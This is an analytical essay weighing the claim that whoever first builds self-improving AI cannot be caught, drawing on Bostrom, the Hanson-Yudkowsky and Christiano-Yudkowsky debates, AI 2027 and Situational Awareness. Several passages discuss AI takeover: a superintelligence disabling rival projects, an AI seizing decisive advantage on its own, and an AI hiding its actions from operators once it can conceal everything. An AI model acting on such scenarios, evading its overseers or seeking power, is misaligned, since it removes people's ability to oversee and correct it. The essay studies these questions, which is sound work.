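# The claim that whoever first builds self-improving AI can never be caught, and how to judge it

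## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress gets faster and faster because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Many forecasts of such a period include the claim that the first company or country to build self-improving AI will pull so far ahead that nobody else can ever catch up.

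*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert statements, lays out the reasoning behind the claim. Today the abilities of human researchers limit how fast AI improves. Once AI does most or all of the research, the quality of the best available AI sets the pace instead. The leader has the best AI, so the leader improves fastest and the gap can only grow. Even a small lead when AI takes over the research then becomes insurmountable.

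Government officials have to decide whether to believe the claim, because believing that the winner can't be caught changes how much danger seems worth accepting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival looked unacceptable. Investors also encounter the claim. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best 2025/26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those models now exist, so investors can look at how far behind other companies are. The claim also matters to people who write warnings about AI, because a writer who says a race is dangerous since the winner takes everything is also telling governments how much they could gain by winning.

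### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would be "left far behind", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

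That last sentence originally included the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky (2013) leaves the condition out when quoting the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, as do many others. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the full sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

Good wrote that machines would leave people behind, and the passage does not mention a second builder. Suppose two laboratories build ultraintelligent machines a few months apart. Good's argument implies that both machines will leave human intelligence behind, but it implies nothing about the distance between the laboratories. The passage also gives no speed, so an intelligence explosion that took fifty years would fit it. Good did think the matter urgent (he wrote that "the survival of man" depended on building the machine early),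 but the urgency was for humanity as a whole, and he did not mention one country beating another. Getting from Good's argument to the claim that the first builder can never be caught takes at least one more premise, about what happens to the gap between two builders who are both improving.

The modern name for Good's loop is recursive self-improvement: AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The philosopher Toby Ord writes it as a chain, in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a long study from Google DeepMind, distinguish three ways the loop can run:

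- AI can write better code and designs for the next system.
- AI can produce better data, so that the output of one generation trains the next.
- Many AI systems can divide up the work, which frees resources to run more of them.

The term is broad. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for everything from people doing nearly all of the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) objects that some definitions would cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, since tools have always helped people make better tools. It proposes a stricter idea, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute (the processing power used to train AI). A loop can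 therefore exist without an intelligence explosion, which happens only if the loop is strong enough that each round of improvement makes the next one come faster.

### Speed and jumps

Takeoff is the usual word for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Arguments about it tend to confuse how fast progress would be with whether it would jump. A fast takeoff takes days to months, too quick for most institutions to respond. In a continuous takeoff, which can also be fast, AI reaches a slightly lower level of ability before each new one.

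The first nuclear reactor is a clear example of growth that is both fast and continuous. On December 2, 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, a few inches at a time. As Yudkowsky tells it, the neutron level rose after each pull and then leveled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later. That is fourteen doublings, or roughly a 16,000-fold increase.

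Fermi's pile had a threshold. Once each neutron led, on average, to more than one further neutron, the reaction kept itself going, and the average in the pile was only 1.0006. Crossing the threshold changed how the pile behaved, but the neutron level still rose continuously. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and uranium does not have competitors. But the example shows that a threshold, a high speed and a jump are different things, and that the first two can occur without the third.

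AI forecasts can have the same shape. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) describes researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The post compares this to Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep to ski down even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimeter away.

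The term "slow takeoff" is misleading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the definition that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018: the economy doubles its output over four years before it first doubles in a single year. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff is very fast. It might even bring powerful AI sooner, because if AI that helps a little with AI research comes before AI that helps a lot, the acceleration starts earlier. For this reason, the post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

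Whether AI ability jumps or climbs gradually matters to anyone trying to catch up. If it jumps, a rival one week short of the jump has nothing comparable to what the leader has. If it climbs, the rival always has roughly what the leader had a while ago, and how useful that is depends on how fast ability is climbing.

### Time leads and capability leads

The leader is the project or country that is ahead in AI, and the follower is the next one behind it. The gap between them can be stated as a time lead, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, or as a capability lead, which is how much more able the leader's AI is than the follower's at the same moment.

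Take two laboratories, A and B, and suppose that B repeats everything A does exactly six months later. Measure ability, for the sake of the example, by how much research work the AI gets done on one chip in a day. If that figure doubles once a year, A's AI is about 1.4 times as able as B's. If it doubles every month, A's AI is 64 times as able. In general the ratio is

$$\text{capability lead} = 2^{L/D}$$

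where *L* is the time lead and *D* is the time that ability takes to double. B has not slipped by a single day in the second case. It is still six months behind, and it will still have what A has now in six months.

So faster progress can turn an unchanged time lead into a very large capability lead, which seems to be the main reason for the intuition that the first to self-improve wins. Ord correctly argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the capability gap to a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But "nobody can ever catch up" is a stronger claim. It means that B never reaches A's current level, or at least never closes the gap, and a large capability ratio on a given day does not establish that.

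A lead in months can be measured backward or forward. The backward measure is how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. The forward measure is how many months the leader could stand still and remain ahead. If B repeats A's path, both are six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, separates the two measures. In its example, the follower is six months behind by the backward measure but needs twelve months to catch a leader who stops.

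The difference comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and products to others through publication, trade, imitation, staff moves or theft. Gan's follower gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, which contributes less as the gap closes and there is less left to learn. Gan took the six and twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81% follows from them, so none of these numbers was measured in real laboratories. Still, anyone who claims a "six-month lead" should say which kind of lead they mean.

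### Ahead for now, ahead for good, able to dominate

"Ahead" also comes in three strengths, and evidence for a weak one often does duty for a strong one.

A leader is ahead for now if its AI is better today but the follower might still catch up. Better test scores or products show only this kind of lead. A leader is ahead for good, or has a permanent lead, if the follower cannot catch up by any means available to it. Those means include copying, stealing, buying more chips and hiring the leader's staff, so a follower whose own research is slower may still catch up. A leader is able to dominate if it has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

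That last phrase is vague. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first in a series of essays, offers a testable version, in which an actor must have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues developing its own. The essay's historical parallel is the early Cold War. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and the Soviet Union did not. Some American hawks urged a preventive war while that advantage lasted. Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill, and as the Soviet Union built bombers and then long-range missiles, the chance of striking without massive retaliation dwindled.

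The United States' lead was temporary. Whether the country could ever dominate depends on how much weight one gives to the will to act, and by the essay's definition it probably couldn't.

These strengths can't be put in a single order. Laboratory A could stay exactly six months ahead of B forever without being able to force B to do anything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument: very advanced AI might let a leader dominate rivals who have only today's AI, but not rivals whose AI is slightly behind the leader's. Conversely, a leader with only a temporary lead might use it to shut down every other AI program. Amadori and colleagues say a leader would make its position permanent this way, by threat or by force. The lead would then last because the leader stopped the others, not because of self-improvement alone.

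The claim is that whoever first builds self-improving AI will stay ahead permanently. People who use it as a reason to race usually need a stronger claim, that the leader could also dominate everyone else.

### Where things stand in late 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, which openly pursue automated AI research. Ord notes that the companies increasingly talk about having AI do more of the work of designing and building its successor, which they hope and fear could speed up progress radically. Genewein and colleagues point to loops that already run with people involved, such as AI that helps design chips or searches for better network designs, but write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

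This makes "the first to build self-improving AI" ambiguous. Several laboratories already fit Ord's inclusive definition, and none has become impossible to catch as a result. Under the stricter test of self-sustaining acceleration, it is hard to tell who would qualify, because the laboratories keep adding chips, and progress from more chips looks much like progress from the self-improvement loop.

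Checking the claim then goes in this order:

1. Split it into premises that can fail separately, beginning with Bostrom's argument for how a leader gets a decisive advantage.
2. Ask whether capability would jump or climb.
3. Estimate how strongly AI research would speed itself up, using the measurements of speed-up so far.
4. Work out whether a head start grows, holds or shrinks while that happens, in time as well as in capability.
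5. Measure the lead that exists now, and how fast rivals copy.
6. Ask what could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.
7. Allow for what rivals would do before the lead matures, since they can read the same forecasts.
8. Combine the answers, and report them without promising anyone a prize.

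## Split the claim into premises that can be checked one at a time

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the most careful argument for expecting one AI project to pull far ahead of the others. Bostrom first asks how long a takeoff would last, then compares the answer with the usual lag between rival projects.

### How long a takeoff would last

Bostrom starts with a single machine at human level and asks how soon it would reach strong superintelligence, by which he means intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. He writes the speed of the climb as a fraction:

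$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the machine, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve, so when recalcitrance is high, a lot of effort produces little progress. Bostrom admits that the equation is "merely qualitative" until someone works out how to measure these things. It is still useful for sorting considerations, because anything that affects the speed must affect either the effort or the difficulty.

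Bostrom gives several reasons why difficulty might be low around human level. One missing insight might be holding the algorithms back, so that a system leaps past the human range once somebody finds it. A system that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read at machine speed, could get through the Library of Congress in weeks. The project could also buy more computers and run more copies. The reading example no longer fits, because developers now train models on internet text from the start, so a model that reaches human level has no comparable store of unread text to learn from. The hardware argument holds only in part. Bostrom imagined spending a million dollars to scale up a PC program by a factor of thousands, which nobody can do with a system that already fills a data center. But the chips that trained a model can run a great many copies of it.

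Effort should rise too, because people put more money and talent into a machine that shows promise, and the machine itself takes over more of the work. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where the machine contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. Past that point, any gain in its ability also adds to the effort going into the next gain.

To show how strong this could be, he works through an example. Suppose that people put in a constant effort *c* and that the machine's ability *I* doubles every 18 months, roughly what better chips and better software had delivered in the past. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if difficulty falls as ability rises, so he sets recalcitrance at 1/*I*. Then he lets the machine add its own effort, equal to *I*:

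$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

At the crossover *I* equals *c*, so total effort has doubled. Under the formula, ability then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom notes that physical limits would stop growth from following the formula before then.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that effort was constant. If people had been raising their effort as fast as ability grew, the same 18-month doublings would mean that difficulty had stayed flat, and the example would produce ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, though he can't rule out a slow one.

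### Takeoff time against the distance between rivals

Those equations describe only one project. To apply the argument to a race, Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length and compares them with history. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days (he later extends this to weeks), a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A takeoff of three months, which many people would call fast, is moderate on this scale.

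For the distance between rivals he uses six technologies that the Cold War superpowers considered strategically important:

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 |
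| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb evidently run to the first Soviet two-stage weapon in November 1955, and not to the smaller device of 1953.)

Half of the gaps are four months or less, and the rest are three years or more. Bostrom sums them up as "a few months to a few years", which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. So if takeoff is fast, he thinks it highly unlikely that two projects' takeoffs would overlap, because the first would finish before the second began. If it is slow, several projects would very probably go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate. If it is moderate, either outcome is possible.

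These gaps are good evidence that leaders usually have some margin, but they don't give much reason to think a lead can be permanent, because the second country also succeeded in all six races. Spying, published information and knowing that the thing could be done often helped the country that was behind. None of these technologies helped its owner invent the next version, so the table can't show whether a gap would grow if the technology could improve itself.

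Bostrom also gives older examples. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years, punishing anyone who revealed the method with death, but such leads have become much shorter since. He suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison to AI, because they need no factories. British government cryptographers discovered the two central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, so secrecy preserved the British lead for only a few years.

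The moderate case matters most for the claim that the first can never be caught, and Bostrom gives a worked example of it. Takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months before the follower. It reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, before the follower reaches the crossover in month 15. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could turn it into "permanent control by disabling the competing projects".

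If the leader in this example leaves the follower alone, the follower reaches strong superintelligence in month 18, six months after the leader and as far behind as it was at the start. Self-improvement gives the leader a few months of enormous superiority, but the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to disable the other project.

Bostrom also considers whether a leader would do that, using the example of the American nuclear monopoly. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike during that period. The government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI in the same position would hesitate less than a government, since it might not share the human aversion to risk and would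 not have to fear conspirators within its own ranks. That argument applies to an AI acting for itself. A government that controls such an AI still has the old reasons to hold back, though Bostrom expects a large enough technological lead to make the drawbacks much smaller.

He also discusses copying, which he compares to a headwind against the leader. But a project that is far behind might be unable to use the leader's ideas even if it could get them, just as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. An AI-run project would also have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe.

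In *Superintelligence 7*, an installment of an online reading group, Grace (2014) pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the comments, Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He added that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. AI companies now spend tens of billions, so they would need a smaller productivity gain to reach that scale.

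### The claim in later texts

Anthropic made the bluntest version of the claim in its 2023 pitch deck, where it predicted that the "companies" that trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The sentences that Amadori and colleagues reproduce from TechCrunch's report contain no argument for this. The prediction also differs from the claim that the first to build self-improving AI wins, because it is about who trains the best models, and several companies could be ahead together.

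Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a short lead in AI could give a decisive military advantage. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a two-year lead would equal twenty years or more of weapons development. He sees about the same gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 31 tanks in the ground war and Iraq lost over 3,000. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is well beyond it.

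Aschenbrenner thinks rivals could still catch up. He expects China to build more power plants and data centers than the United States and, unless American laboratories improve their security, to steal their algorithms or even a finished model. A stolen automated researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion. If China were also less cautious, he writes, it could reach superintelligence first.

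Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more guarded than the company's pitch deck. He describes two possible worlds in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). If China gets millions of advanced chips, both countries will have very powerful AI. If it doesn't, only the United States and its allies will, at least temporarily. He calls it unclear whether that second world would last, but sees "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can eventually help make smarter AI. In this version, the lead comes from chips, and self-improvement might extend it afterwards.

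The most detailed version is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors. They imagine a leading company called OpenBrain, with other companies three to nine months behind it and the best Chinese laboratory about six months behind. AI help makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. That multiplier rises to 2, then to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and 10 by mid-2027.

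These multipliers are smaller than they look, for two reasons. First, AI 2027 attributes only about half of AI progress to better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old pace, a multiplier of 4 makes overall progress about 2.5 times as fast. Second, huge numbers of AI workers produce only modest speed-ups. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI coder in March 2027, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier is still only 4, because coding is only one of the bottlenecks in research.

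In *AI 2027*, China catches up by theft when its spies copy the parameters of OpenBrain's best model in under two hours in February 2027. By the time superintelligence is close, China is still "just a few months behind". The scenario is deliberately on the fast side. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, calls it "an 80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

Amadori and colleagues call the view that whoever first builds superintelligent AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else the "dominance doctrine". The argument that a gap "could only grow" once AI does the research faces an obvious objection, that chips or electricity would run short. The doctrine's answer is that AI might deal with those shortages too, for example by speeding up the design and production of chips.

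### Seven premises

Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, has already taken apart the argument for racing. He separates four theses: that an AI able to give one superpower world domination is possible at all, that it would be good for the United States to get there first, that the country can do it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is still its best bet once rivals react. In his view people argue about the last and take the other three for granted. He leaves recursive self-improvement as one large unknown, however, and asks what it requires and what its limits are. The claim that the first can never be caught sits mostly inside that unknown, and it needs these premises:

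1. **A threshold exists.** At some level of ability, AI takes over AI research and progress changes character. If AI takes over the work a little at a time, it may be hard to say who was first, or why being first by a week should matter.
2. **Progress beyond the threshold feeds on itself.** Each improvement has to speed up the next one by enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding more. This is Bostrom's fraction after the crossover.
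3. **Someone crosses with a margin.** Two projects that cross in the same week have no leader worth the name.
4. **The margin widens.** The follower goes through the same feedback loop later. For a lead to become permanent through research alone, the follower has to fall further behind in time as well as in capability.
5. **Others cannot copy.** Theft, leaks, published papers, departing staff and imitation of the leader's products must all fail to close the gap.
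6. **The leader makes the gap lasting.** Progress may level off, and a leader who has stopped improving is easy to approach. The leader therefore has to do something during the good months that still holds afterwards, such as disabling rivals or controlling the supply of chips.
7. **Nobody stops the leader.** Rival states, the leader's own government and the leader's own staff all have to let this happen.

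The fourth and sixth premises can partly substitute for each other. A leader who disables every rival in the first month doesn't need the margin to widen any further, but a leader who never interferes with anyone does. Either way, the leader needs an initial margin and needs other people not to intervene before the lead becomes impossible to overcome.

*AI 2027* gives a reason to worry that progress could level off. Suppose AI made research on algorithms 100 times as fast, and research at the ordinary pace would have run into diminishing returns and hard limits after five to ten years. The AI would then reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. The leader would be far ahead during those weeks, then wait at the limit while the follower approached.

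The next table sorts the texts by premise. "Asserts" means the text states the premise, or builds it into its story, without serious qualification. "Hedges" means the text presents the premise as possible, conditional, or something that could go wrong. "Denies" means the text predicts the opposite unless something changes. "Omits" means the text doesn't address the premise. The Anthropic column covers only the sentences from the deck that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, and the last column covers their summary of the doctrine.

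| Premise | Bostrom | Anthropic deck | Situational Awareness | Amodei | AI 2027 | Dominance doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold exists | hedges | omits | asserts | omits | hedges | asserts |
| Progress feeds on itself | asserts | omits | asserts | hedges | asserts | asserts |
| Someone crosses with a margin | asserts | asserts | hedges | hedges | asserts | asserts |
| The margin widens | hedges | omits | asserts | hedges | hedges | asserts |
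| Others cannot copy | hedges | omits | denies | hedges | denies | omits |
| The leader makes it lasting | hedges | omits | asserts | hedges | hedges | asserts |
| Nobody stops the leader | hedges | omits | hedges | omits | hedges | omits |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. For *AI 2027*, "hedges" seemed fairer than "asserts". It has milestones, such as the first AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding, but the research multiplier climbs in steps and no single milestone sets off the explosion. Bostrom could count as asserting that a leader would make the gap last, since he thinks a superintelligent power would probably do so if its advantage were big enough.

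The rows on copying and on interference don't depend on such close judgments. None of these writers asserts that rivals can't copy, and the two who describe copying in most detail, Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team, expect it to succeed. None of them asserts that the rest of the world will stand by, either. Bostrom expects governments to seize projects that seem close to takeoff on their own territory, and says that a powerful state might steal or destroy a project abroad. Aschenbrenner foresees "a big incentive" to knock out the enemy's computing clusters early. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander imagines China learning that it will get superintelligence three months after America. He thinks China might consider striking American data centers, or that the danger of such strikes might make a deal possible.

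Anyone who hears the claim stated without qualification can therefore ask what the speaker has assumed about theft and about the other side's response. The people who have thought longest about the subject were least willing to accept those premises.

### From "could be decisive" to "cannot be caught"

The unhedged claim often begins as a hedged one, and the change can happen within a single chapter, as it does in *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner writes that if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, it's plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive. Later he writes that governments will realize that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". In a footnote near the end, someone ahead "will have irreversibly pulled away". By then he has dropped the condition, replaced "could" with "will", and turned a decisive lead into an irreversible one, without adding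 an argument for any of these changes.

The same thing happens when one author summarizes others. Amadori and colleagues write that under the dominance doctrine any actor who crosses the threshold first, "with even a small lead", could make that lead insurmountable. They support this with four quotations, three of them hedged. Amodei says a temporary lead "could be parlayed" into a durable one, Aschenbrenner uses the word "plausible", and the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also writes that it is "plausible" that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Only the fourth, from a deck Anthropic was using to raise money, is as categorical as the sentence it supports. Amadori and colleagues do say that many experts hedge, but a reader who remembers only that one sentence will think the experts are surer than they are.

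Journalists can drop the hedge even when they quote it. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* presents Amodei's essay as a choice between an all-powerful American AI dominating the world and an all-powerful Chinese one. Directly below, it quotes him saying it's unclear whether an American lead would last. Amodei did warn that China could take a commanding lead, but the alternative he gave to American leadership was a world in which both countries have powerful AI.

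The flat version also blurs the difference between staying ahead permanently and being able to dominate. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), argues that an AI could gain a decisive advantage without a rapid takeoff if its ability to attack in one area, such as biological weapons, exceeded everyone's ability to defend, provided that it could also keep itself running afterwards. Sotala has in mind an AI acting on its own, but the same reasoning applies to a state whose rivals are only a few weeks behind.

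Mateusz argues the reverse, that being "merely much more powerful" doesn't allow a country to impose its will. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and did not get the governments it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off outsiders. As he admits, nobody has much to gain from conquering the island, so it is weak evidence about great powers. The wars are better evidence, and they suggest that a leader in AI could stay ahead for decades without being able to make a large, nuclear-armed rival obey.

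## Ask whether capability would jump or climb

Laboratory B is again six months behind laboratory A, whose AI is about 1.4 times as able. If A finds a trick that makes its AI a hundred times as able overnight, the ratio rises to about 140, which is why a jump would make the advantage of being first so large. If B finds the same trick six months later, the ratio drops back to 1.4, so A's overwhelming superiority lasts only until a rival repeats the jump.

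If capability climbs rather than jumps, A never gets that period of superiority. A steep climb can still give A a big lead, but B would have AI good enough to defend its computers, do its research and earn it money.

### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one project could outpace the rest of the world. In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) summarizes it, people build an AI that is better than they are at building AI. It soon builds a smarter one, and within weeks or even hours this repeated improvement produces an AI that could take over the world. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he pictured many people improving many technologies over decades, each technology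 providing a starting point for others, as gears did for steam engines and steam engines for railroads.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opens with UberTool, an imaginary company that makes tools for improving tools. It keeps its best work to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

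Hanson then gives the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood where computing was going long before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team working on this loop. But the tools didn't make the team radically better at improving them. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have helped. He argues that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

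Hanson also lists what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks shrink it because others copy the best, and trade shrinks it because a firm that buys from its rivals shares its gains with them. Hanson thinks these factors explain why big innovations have produced such different winners. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread to many peoples, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

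Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't, since a better mouse doesn't improve the engineer's mind, but a better AI design improves the AI that designs the next one. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than teams of human toolmakers do.

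Yudkowsky's best evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which he emphasizes in a later exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Evolution added only a modest number of genes to something like a chimpanzee. It selected the resulting brain for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but that brain was general enough to build nuclear plants. So a small change in design can sometimes open up a great many skills at once. An AI project that found such a change could also make its "brain" a hundred times bigger by adding chips, which evolution could not do.

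This is a strong argument that a jump is possible, but a weaker one that a single project would have the result to itself, because a small change is also easier to steal or rediscover. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the AI systems of the previous few years had refuted Hanson. He said DeepMind's programs had broken the trend in Go and stunned researchers in protein folding, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown a breadth of skill that Hanson's followers didn't expect. He added that he had been wrong too, because events had moved even further from Hanson's view than he predicted. Yudkowsky was right about breadth, and today's models are broader still. But several companies now sell such models, so Hanson's view of who would end up holding the technology has held up better.

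### Slightly worse AI first

Paul Christiano made the most influential case for a climb in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. The essay introduced the test that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year.

A commenter on *a slow takeoff might still look fast* worked out how fast AI would have to grow to fail the test. Suppose AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. In the year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, the total goes from 2 units to 4, the first one-year doubling. Over the previous four years, AI output went from almost nothing to 100% of human output, so the total went from about 1 unit to 2. A little growth in human output makes that slightly more than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

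If AI output grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI had added only about 12% to human output. The takeoff would count as fast even though AI output never jumped. A takeoff can therefore fail the test because of a steep climb as easily as because of a jump. The commenter once put the chance of failing at 30% and has since raised it to 40–50%.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks people will build a slightly worse AI before they build an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, so by the time the better one arrives, the world will already be using its predecessors for research, business and war. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone would have had reason to raise half as much, train an AI that could only transform the world,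 and make enormous profits in the meantime. Likewise, a rival could have spent less, sooner, on a smaller military advantage and used it to seize the leader's project.

Yudkowsky replies that an earlier system can have 95% of the ideas and almost none of the effect. Nobody built a company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and got 10% of Amazon's market value. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. He thinks the effect can also jump when the technology doesn't. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it's doing has a strong reason to behave, because its operators would catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything.

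Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, so selection didn't favor a moderately useful one. AI companies, however, are trying to make their systems as useful as possible at every stage. Yudkowsky says this only shows that AI *might* go differently, and that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default without arguing for it.

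Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. But Yudkowsky thinks the mediocre stage might last a month, or an hour, because self-improvement could have a threshold like the one in Fermi's nuclear pile. Christiano replies that if AI keeps getting better at research, it should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. He finds it strange to suppose that AI would contribute little until it could double its ability every ten seconds. When AI overtakes human researchers, he expects it to take something like a year to become twice as useful, with later doublings coming faster, perhaps in six months and then three.

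That seems right as long as people actually use the mediocre AI for research. Christiano says that if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, and then later start, a hard takeoff becomes very likely. A government that banned automated research and then lifted the ban in a panic could cause the jump it feared.

He also explains the jump in Go by noting that a field is easier to improve suddenly when few people have spent money on it, and that DeepMind brought a large team to a problem small groups had been working on. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected that to reach trillions. A company would have to outdo a whole industry to surprise everyone in a field that large. This is a good reason to expect fewer jumps in the abilities that companies are competing over, but it has little bearing on abilities that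 nobody is trying to sell.

### What a climb leaves for the winner

Christiano's essay, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, says that a fast takeoff would give whoever first develops human-level AI a massive advantage over the rest of the world and great freedom in deciding what to do with it. In a slow takeoff, other groups would already have AI that is nearly as good.

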